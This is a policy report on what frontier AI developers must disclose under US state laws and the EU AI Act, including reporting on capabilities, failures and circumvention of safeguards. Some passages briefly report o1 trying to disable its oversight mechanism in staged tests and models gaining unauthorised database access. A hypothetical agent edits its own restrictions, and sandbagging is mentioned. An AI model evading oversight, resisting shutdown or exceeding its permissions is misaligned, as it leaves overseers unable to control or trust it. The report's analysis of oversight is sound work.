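# Public reporting on AI capabilities, limitations and attempts to get around safeguards: what companies must disclose

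## Background: what companies are asked to report, and where the duty came from

In public reporting on frontier AI, the companies that build the most capable AI models disclose what those models can do, where they fail, and how people or the models themselves have got around safeguards. Until 2025, companies did this mostly because they had promised to. Since then, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written much of it into law.

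The laws concern *frontier models*, which the US state laws define as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The threshold comes from an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted that the threshold is useful mainly because developers can estimate the computation before training starts. They also noted that it does not account for how people will get access to the model or what they will use it for, and they advised lawmakers to use it only as a first filter, if at all.

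### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

A developer first trains a neural network on an enormous body of text, code and images, adjusting the network's internal numbers, its *weights*, until it predicts such material well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse certain requests. Even before the first stage begins, the company has a budget, a schedule and a forecast. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a company could disclose at that point: the expected dates and computation, a description of the data (for instance, how much of it consists of biological sequences), the expected level of ability, and whether that level is near any danger threshold the company has set. Outsiders usually learn of the model much later, when the company announces it.

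Companies are also asked to report on their tests. A *capability evaluation* measures what the model can do, especially where the ability could cause severe harm, as with work on pathogens or breaking into computer systems. The results depend a good deal on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability with tools, prompting or extra training. A low score can mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers gave up early. The developer can judge which far better than any reader can, because it knows how many hours the testers spent and which attempts they dropped. The same is true of tests by outside firms. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to disclose how long outside testers had access, how deep that access was, whether the company paid them, and what it allowed them to publish.

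How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on whether and how the developer releases it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which lets researchers inspect the model closely but leaves the developer with little view of how people use it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Anyone with an account can then query the model, but the terms of service often forbid the probing that safety research needs. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work. Companies also use models internally before release, when outsiders may not know the models exist.

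Developers monitor hosted models once the public is using them. OpenAI described its methods in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It said it looks for misuse using classifiers (programs that sort content by type), fixed rules, content review systems, and manual and automated analysis. This monitoring gives a company at least a partial count, which outsiders don't have, of how often people attack its *safeguards*, meaning the trained refusals, filters, account checks and other measures that prevent misuse and keep a model within its limits.

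Companies published little of this while disclosure was voluntary. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they published. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures taken against them, and 15% for the model's effects once in use.

### Two senses of circumvention

People use the word "circumvention" for two different events. One is *user circumvention*, in which a person gets a model to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. For example, someone asks a chatbot to write a threatening letter to a neighbour, is refused, and then gets the same letter by asking for it as a scene in a novel. A "jailbreak" is one form of user circumvention.

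Suppose an office worker asks a coding agent, a model that can operate a computer, to repair a program. The repair requires changing a file that the firm has barred the agent from changing. Without being asked to, the agent edits the setting that imposes the bar and finishes the job. This is *model circumvention*, which means that a model evades the restrictions or monitoring placed on it.

Early evidence of models trying to get around safeguards came from staged tests. In one that Bommasani and colleagues describe, testers led OpenAI's o1 model to believe that it was being watched and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, and in 5% of cases it tried to deactivate the oversight mechanism. By November 2026, incidents had also occurred outside tests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is carrying out its law, reports that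 models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

The difference matters for reporting largely because it affects who else could find out. A person who gets past a chatbot's safeguards knows it and may post the exchange online, where other people can see it and try the same thing. When a model evades a control inside the developer's own systems, the only trace may be in the developer's logs. The public then depends on the company to notice the event and disclose it, whether voluntarily or because it is required to.

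### Four channels

What a developer knows can leave the company by four routes.

Public documents are the most familiar form of reporting. They include the *safety framework*, which sets out how a company assesses and limits severe risks across all its models; the *system card*, an often very long account of one model's tests, behaviour and safeguards; and the *transparency report*, which US state laws require when a developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Companies now write some of these documents with specific laws in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, restates parts of the company's existing safety approach to address specific regulatory obligations. Researchers and journalists read these documents, as do officials who want to know whether a company kept its commitments.

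A confidential filing goes to a government body and is not published. In California, the largest developers send assessments of the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories give a *Model Report* to the European Commission's AI Office. Officials use these filings to judge matters that a company would not, or should not, make public.

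An incident report is different because an event triggers it. The state laws call a reportable event a *critical safety incident*, and companies report it to officials who may have to act quickly.

The fourth route is disclosure to business customers. A bank that builds an advice service on someone else's model needs to know where the model fails and which uses the developer considers unsafe. EU law requires developers to give this kind of information to companies that build on their models. Its readers are the customer's engineers and compliance staff.

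The same finding can appear differently in each kind of disclosure. Suppose a developer finds that a filter for questions about dangerous pathogens works well in English and badly in Portuguese. The system card might give a single success rate, so someone who read only that would not be able to tell that the problem existed. A confidential filing could break the rate down by language without revealing the gap to people who would exploit it. A customer in Brazil needs a plain warning not to rely on the filter. An incident report would be due only if an event met the legal definition. If a user got past the filter but did no harm, that would probably be only a *near miss*, a failure of safeguards without the harm that makes it reportable.

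### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The split between what companies publish and what they share privately is older than the laws. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces in full. Under the sixth, companies would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and the uses for which a model is and is not suited. Circumvention falls instead under the second, where companies agreed to work toward "information sharing among companies and governments" on subjects including "attempts to circumvent safeguards".

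Commentators at the time differed on who the companies had agreed to share information with. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, described companies sharing with each other what they learned about how malicious users could get past safeguards. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, included civil society and academia among the recipients. The wider reading has some basis, since the companies undertook to engage with civil society and academia "as appropriate", but the commitment itself names only companies and governments.

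The public reports were also to include the results of adversarial testing, in which people invited by the company try to make the model misbehave before release. In practice, information about real attacks would be shared only within a closed group. The commitments do not explain this difference, but a plausible reason is that a company can publish a test result as a rate of success or failure, whereas a useful description of a real attack would also show readers how to carry it out.

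These promises carried no penalty for breaking them and applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Companies could also withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if they thought publishing them would be irresponsible. In the preamble reprinted in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), the White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for another group of companies that September, kept the public-reporting promise.

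In October 2023 the G7 governments issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which has much the same structure. Inflection AI, which supported the code, presented it as building on the White House list in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. Under the code's third action, developers publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" on every significant release, keep them up to date, and make them clear enough for the businesses and people who use the model to interpret its output. The fourth action covers information sharing among industry, governments, civil society and academia. It adds incident reporting, which the July list had not mentioned, and also covers "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". In the OECD's vocabulary, which the code builds on, an AI actor is a person or organisation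 with a role in a system's life, so the clause refers to them rather than to AI systems. A model's evasion of its own controls would have to be reported under "incidents" or dangerous capabilities.

The third text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The new element was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories also reaffirmed public reporting of capabilities and limitations. They repeated the promise to "work toward information sharing", but without the words about circumventing safeguards.

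The Seoul commitments included a general rule about what companies should make public. Companies would be open about how they carried out the commitments unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the details they could not publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Each company decides for itself whether publishing would be disproportionate, and an outsider who has not seen the withheld material cannot easily dispute its judgment.

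Only some of the signatories complied. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the French summit. Ten of them had been among the original sixteen signatories; IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were signatories not on the list. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how international meetings had by then turned from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption, while American state legislatures moved to make publishing a safety framework a legal requirement.

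### "Trust but verify"

California turned to disclosure after a stronger bill failed. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to build in specific controls, such as the ability to shut a model down, and would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do. Their working group published the California Report in June 2025.

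Bommasani and colleagues argue that lawmakers who act on thin evidence may write useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. The researchers propose favouring policies that produce evidence. In their view, the state should rely on developers' expertise and have them publish what they find, because developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models and know more than anyone about what they have built.

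The case for verifying what companies disclose comes from history. Tobacco companies confirmed through their own research that smoking was harmful, and spent decades telling the public that the science was unsettled. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with between 63% and 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The authors say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. But they argue that a firm that privately knows of a risk and earns money from the product has a reason to understate that risk, and that a disclosure rule alone does not remove that reason. They therefore wanted independent evaluators with legal protection, safeguards for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events.

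They also argued that disclosure should generally be public, because journalists, academics and civil society often spot harms before governments do. They thought the burden on companies would be modest, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use. This last argument is stronger for existing test results than for tests a company has never run.

The law that followed, SB 53, relies more on trusting companies and less on verifying their claims than the report proposed. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, explicitly tied his bill to the report's approach. An early version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before the final votes. This left enforcement largely dependent on whistleblowers and incident reports, as Transformer's *California's latest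 AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed.

Audits would not have met the main objection to SB 53, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025): the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise. An auditor could confirm every line of a weak framework without making it any stronger. A developer could publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply. It could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version. If it found that a model already in use posed a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 itself would not require it to reduce that risk. Industry critics have complained about the same feature from the opposite side. An analyst for the trade group Chamber of Progress, quoted in Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal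 could pose more risks*, wrote that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm".

Defenders of the approach mostly accept the description but dispute that it is a fault. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room to experiment, so that lawmakers can write firmer rules for risks that have actually appeared. This argument has some force because Bommasani and colleagues judged the methods for testing models "nascent and ad hoc" in 2025, and a standard fixed then would have rested on those methods. Published promises can also gain legal force over time. SB 53 binds companies to their own frameworks, and Transformer suggests that judges may one day use the frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care. Bommasani and colleagues also hoped for a "race to the top" in which no company wants to be seen with the weakest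 safeguards. They offered this as a prediction, without evidence from the AI industry, and it works only if readers can tell a weak framework from a strong one.

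## What California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later and repeat most of its wording. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, all three follow one "core regulatory template".

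### An imaginary release in California

Suppose a company called Corbel starts training a general-purpose model in February 2026 and plans to sell access to it in September. It expects to use 8 × 10^25 operations on the first stage of training. It will then use another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and Corbel's software adjusts it based on its results.

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Corbel's total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the law covers the model, although neither stage would have crossed the threshold alone. Corbel also has duties before it finishes training. The law's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training such a model and intends to use that much computing power, so Corbel qualifies in February.

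The heavier duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. If Corbel had $350 million in revenue in 2025 and its parent company had $400 million, Corbel is large for all of 2026. An independent start-up with the same model and revenue would not be. A firm that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large only in 2027.

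### What the safety framework has to cover

As a large developer, Corbel must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists ten topics. Half of them concern the risk from a model:

- the thresholds Corbel uses to decide whether a capability could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one;
- how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
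- its use of outside evaluators;
- the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The rest cover which outside standards the company draws on, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it responds to critical safety incidents, how it makes sure staff follow the framework, and when it revises the document.

Corbel has to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, but it can set its threshold for biological weapons wherever it likes. The list does at least let a reader see which topics Corbel has dealt with in a single vague sentence.

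The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the framework much more than the list does. The harm must come from a single incident of one of three kinds: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion with no meaningful human oversight; or a model evades the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time. Help with weapons is the only way a person might misuse a model that clearly counts. As worded, the definition excludes a hacker who gets past a model's safeguards and then directs it closely through an attack, because a human is supervising.

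### The report on release day

In June Corbel gives an outside testing firm access to the model, and in July its own engineers start using it. Neither step requires Corbel to publish anything about the model. That duty begins at *deployment*, which means making the model available to a third party for use, and access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. During these months Corbel sends the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments it makes of its internal use, while the public sees only its framework.

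The transparency report is due in September, before or at the moment customers get access. Every frontier developer, large or small, must include:

- its website;
- a way for a person to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of:

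- the assessments of catastrophic risk they made under their framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps they took to meet the framework's requirements for this model.

Corbel can put all of this in its system card instead of writing a separate document, and it can redact some material if it explains why.

A start-up below the revenue line could release a model as capable as Corbel's and meet its publication duty in full by publishing the seven basic items, such as that the model works in English and Spanish, produces text and is meant for writing and programming. None of the seven covers the model's dangerous capabilities or where it fails. "Restrictions on use" comes closest, but a company may forbid medical use because its model is bad at medicine or because its lawyers are cautious, and readers can't tell which from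 the rule. The voluntary pledges of 2023 were broader on this point, since companies had promised to report capabilities and limitations in general.

The report covers dangerous capabilities only in the four summaries, which describe the assessments Corbel made "pursuant to" its framework. Unless the framework provides for testing whether the model can help someone culture a virus, for example, Corbel has no such result to summarise. The law also does not define how full a summary must be. Corbel might write that it assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, that the model reached none of its thresholds, and that one outside firm took part. If true, those statements would seem to cover all four items, but readers would not know how close the model came to a threshold or how hard the testers had tried.

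The law refers to model circumvention in its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and in the framework topic on internal use. It doesn't mention user circumvention by name, but there is a reasonable case that the law covers this too. The framework has to address safeguards and outside checks on their effectiveness, and nobody can judge how effective a refusal is without trying to get past it. An assessment of whether a model would give expert help with a weapon also means little unless it considers users with jailbreaks. But on this reading, reporting on jailbreaks depends on the company doing the assessment well. A developer that measured only how often its model refuses plain requests could summarise that result and leave out jailbreaks.

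In the bill's opening findings, the California Legislature wrote that public trust would benefit from more information about "frontier AI capabilities" and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The binding provisions do not prescribe a format or a set of tests. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as "a very light-touch approach", which seems accurate for the release-day report requirement.

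### What has to be updated

Corbel must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this wording, Corbel could loosen a threshold on 1 September, release the model on 15 September and publish the change on 1 October. Anyone who compared the report with the framework on release day would be using an outdated copy.

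The transparency report has no such cycle. A new one is due when Corbel deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide what qualifies. Each therefore sets its own standard, publicly and in advance. Smaller developers have no framework and need not explain how they decide. If Corbel or an outside researcher discovers in December that the unchanged model can do something nobody had tested for, Corbel has no duty to revise the September report.

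### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced much of the original text with language from California's law. The first version covered only models that exceeded both the 10^26 threshold and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment removed the cost condition, which slightly widens the law.

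The New York State Senate's codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) uses California's lists of what the framework and the transparency report must contain. However, New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California's only has to describe how the company approaches it. New York officials therefore have firmer grounds to reject a framework with one sentence per topic, if they choose to.

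The Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This covers any model sold nationwide, but could exclude one that a company uses only inside its California offices. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research.

Two other additions have no counterpart in California. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not the model. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will at least learn which firms consider themselves large frontier developers. Under the New York State Senate text, the office can also write rules and may consider further publication requirements, such as what companies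 disclose after an incident. California would need a new statute to do the same.

Illinois also requires the filing, but developers must renew it every year, rather than every two years as in New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also requires large developers to provide the four risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could make it much easier to compare one company's reports over time, provided the companies put figures in them. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Davis Wright Tremaine also counts the Illinois law's bar on local AI rules as distinctive, though California has a narrower bar that covers only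 rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Law firms describe the Illinois timetable differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says "many substantive compliance obligations" begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says only "certain obligations", including the audit, start then. The Act's text supports Latham's reading. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework and audit duties specify 1 January 2028, but the subsection on transparency reports has no date of its own. The 2028 date probably doesn't govern everything in the section, even though it appears in the section's first line, because if it did, the drafters would have had no reason to repeat it for the audit a few paragraphs later.

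| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Ownership and contact statement, filed with the state (large developers) | None | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit (large developers) | None | None | From 2028 |

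During 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's report to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but does not yet require the developer to have a framework. In practice, a company of that size will already have published one for California, and the Illinois definition, "documented technical and organizational protocols", is broad enough to include it.

### The compute threshold

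All of these duties depend on a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the newest evidence suggests that many leading models fall below it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less, including some that were the most capable of their time. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quoted the further remark that many had used "considerably less" and pointed to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figures include reinforcement learning.

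That last detail matters because all three states include reinforcement learning, in identical words. The claim covers only "most" models, so it doesn't establish that any particular Claude model is exempt, and another forum user replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. A company's own total may also differ from the legal one, which includes everything the developer has done to a "preceding foundation model".

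Suppose Corbel has a smaller base model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train, and it adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to make version 1. The total is 9 × 10^25, below the laws' threshold. If Corbel makes version 2 by training version 1 with another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws cover it. If Corbel instead goes back to the base model and applies a single, better round of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, version 2 totals 9.5 × 10^25 and the laws don't cover it, even though it might be just as capable.

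The laws are less clear about the computation a company uses for abandoned experiments, for generating training data with another model, or for training a large model whose answers a smaller one then learns to imitate. They do not mention these uses, and the natural reading excludes them because they are not part of the model's own training run. But the clause lists what the count "shall include", and a regulator could argue that the list is not complete.

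A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, and if it is large, it needs a framework. But the framework only has to apply to its frontier models, and the company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys one. It could release its other models, which may be most of them, without summarizing any risk assessments and still comply with all three laws. It can choose to publish system cards for those models, but the public would then be relying on voluntary disclosure, which the laws were meant to replace.

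Transparency reports don't include training compute, so when a model comes out without a report, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the company was exempt or in breach. Public estimates of compute don't settle the question. According to Kaplan, estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. The lists of filers in New York and Illinois will help a little, but they name companies rather than individual models.

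The California Legislature expected the definition to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change it. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on compute is simple and can be applied before training, but the result is hard for outsiders to verify. A test based on what the model can do would track the danger more closely, but a company could not be sure the law applied until it had trained the model.

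Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are interested in it as a way for companies to limit their own pace, but neither proposes it for disclosure laws. As a legal threshold, it would leave out reinforcement learning, which compute includes. Lowering the compute threshold would be the simplest fix. That would also cover more models from smaller companies, whose reports need to contain only the seven basic items, and the threshold would need lowering again as training methods improve.

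### Congress and the state laws

No federal law imposes a general duty of this kind. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework for AI as of September 2026. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker, when he signed the Illinois law, said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to do so.

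All three states allow companies to meet some or all state requirements by following a designated federal standard. In California and New York, officials can designate a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents, and a company that meets it satisfies the state's incident-reporting requirement. The requirements for the framework and the transparency report still apply. In Illinois, a company can comply with the whole Act by following a designated federal standard, but that standard must require independent audits.

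Congress could also override the state laws. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so the Act's effect on it would depend largely on what counts as regulating development. The framework duty looks vulnerable because it governs how a company assesses and secures models before release. A transparency report is due only at release, so a state could argue that requiring one regulates the sale of a finished product rather than its development.

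California is moving towards rules that would be much harder to defend on that ground. In November 2026 Governor Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency shutdown powers and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). This cap would regulate development on any reading. If the draft passed in its present form, California might keep its release-day reports but lose the power to set standards that would expand what those reports cover.

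## What the European Union and other governments require, and who sees it

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, covers more models than the American state laws and requires more detail about them, but most of that detail goes to officials. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into products, have applied since 2 August 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with that year's changes marked, shows that the rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Corbel, the imaginary developer from the last section, would have to comply if it sold access in Germany.

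### Three audiences

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must usually write two sets of documents. The first, the technical documentation, describes how the company designed, trained and tested the model, including evaluation results. Corbel keeps this on file and gives it to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, on request. The second is for businesses that build on the model, and it must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Free and open-source models are exempt, except for the most advanced ones, which the Act treats as posing a systemic risk.

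The public gets much less from Article 53. Corbel must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The summary may help a novelist who suspects that Corbel trained on her books, but it doesn't cover what the model can do.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission released in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Transparency chapter provides one form for both sets of documents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the form's categories as licensing, identification, technical specifications, intended uses, integration, training method, data, and energy and computing use. None is for failures, so a hospital supplier that wants to know how often Corbel's model misreads a dosage table would probably have to ask Corbel, which would normally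 have 14 days to reply. The Transparency chapter recommends publishing the documentation but doesn't require it. It leaves the fuller documentation of evaluations to the Safety and Security chapter, because the Act requires it only for models with *systemic risk* (European Commission, 2025).

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that others build. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that is below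 this threshold.

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one. Corbel's main model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, exceeds both. Corbel kept its smaller model to 9.5 × 10^25, which puts it outside all three state laws but well above the EU threshold. Many of the Claude models that Anthropic says it trained with less than 10^26 are probably above the EU threshold too.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company must evaluate the model to find and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with a frontier model has the same duties as Google.

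### What a Model Report contains

The Act gives little guidance on how to report any of this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) provides the detail and commits signatories to write a Model Report for the AI Office. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to public mental health. This is much wider than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It even covers a hacker who closely directs a model through an attack, because the Code's listed risks include making such attacks easier for people.

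On capabilities, Corbel must report "all results" of the evaluations relevant to these risks and explain how it ran and scored them, how it elicited the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. Its elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do. The report must also describe the testers' access and resources. Stating only that the model reached none of Corbel's thresholds might satisfy California, but it would not be nearly enough here.

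Corbel must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose it reports that the model solved 12% of a set of virology tasks, but in a third of the attempts a software tool crashed before the model finished. The chance that five random samples include at least one crash is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%, so an official who read them would probably discover that the score was too low. If only one attempt in twenty had crashed, the chance would be about 23%. Five samples can therefore easily miss rare faults, but the AI Office can ask for more.

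The report must describe every safeguard Corbel uses and its limitations, and compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. If Corbel's case for release depends on a safeguard, Corbel must test that safeguard against attacks, including jailbreaks, and consider how far people have already got around it. The Code explicitly covers attempts by users to get around safeguards, which SB 53 does not mention. It covers attempts by the model itself as part of loss of control, and evaluators must use techniques that reduce the chance of a model deliberately underperforming. Corbel should also tell the AI Office about changes that make oversight harder, for example if people can no longer easily follow the model's written reasoning.

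In the next part of the report, Corbel must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The American reports have no equivalent. Corbel might write that the risk is acceptable as long as its pathogen filter stops 99% of attempts. If a new jailbreak then reduced the figure to 90%, Corbel would have to revise the report because its own justification would no longer hold.

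Corbel still chooses the 99%, though. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the Code lets companies decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough. Her clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: when the model refused a task in a capability evaluation, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model was able but unwilling. She considers this defensible, since it risks overstating a danger rather than missing one, but notes that OpenAI's system card did not distinguish this judgment from a technical choice. Her criticism is a little too strong about scoring, because a Model Report has to explain how the company scored each evaluation, although the company can do that without mentioning that there was a reasonable alternative.

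CSET wrote that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collected what more than a dozen companies had already published on each safety measure in a draft of the code.

### When the report is due

The AI Office must have the report by the time Corbel places the model on the market. Corbel can redact only what national security law requires. If the Office considers Corbel to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately hand over its justification for release and any information about wider changes in the risks. The detailed test results could therefore reach officials three weeks after customers get access. A small company may give less detail but must still report on its evaluations and safeguards, whereas in California it would only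 have to publish seven basic items.

Corbel would not need a Model Report for a model it used only internally, since the commitment applies to models placed on the market. California is stricter, because it requires large developers to send it summaries of the risks from internal use.

The EU is stricter than California after a model's release. California would not require Corbel to update its September report if someone discovered an untested ability in December. A signatory to the EU's Code must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. The Code lists evidence that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate as one example. The signatory must also provide updates on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model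 counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already judged acceptable. Serious incidents have separate deadlines of 2 to 15 days.

### What reaches the public

Signatories need to publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

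The Code doesn't say who decides what is necessary, so Corbel would presumably decide first and the AI Office could disagree later. Corbel might argue that publication is never necessary once officials have the full report. That seems a poor reading because it would leave the measure with no purpose, but the wording gives the company wide discretion.

"Similarly safe or safer" models are also exempt. Suppose Corbel releases a cheaper model, Corbel Mini. Corbel can skip the summary if three conditions hold: Mini scores no higher than a reference model on suitable light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk; Corbel foresees no materially different way for Mini to cause harm; and nothing else suggests a material increase in risk. The reference model can be one that was already on the market when the chapter appeared in July 2025, so the company may never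 have published a summary for either model.

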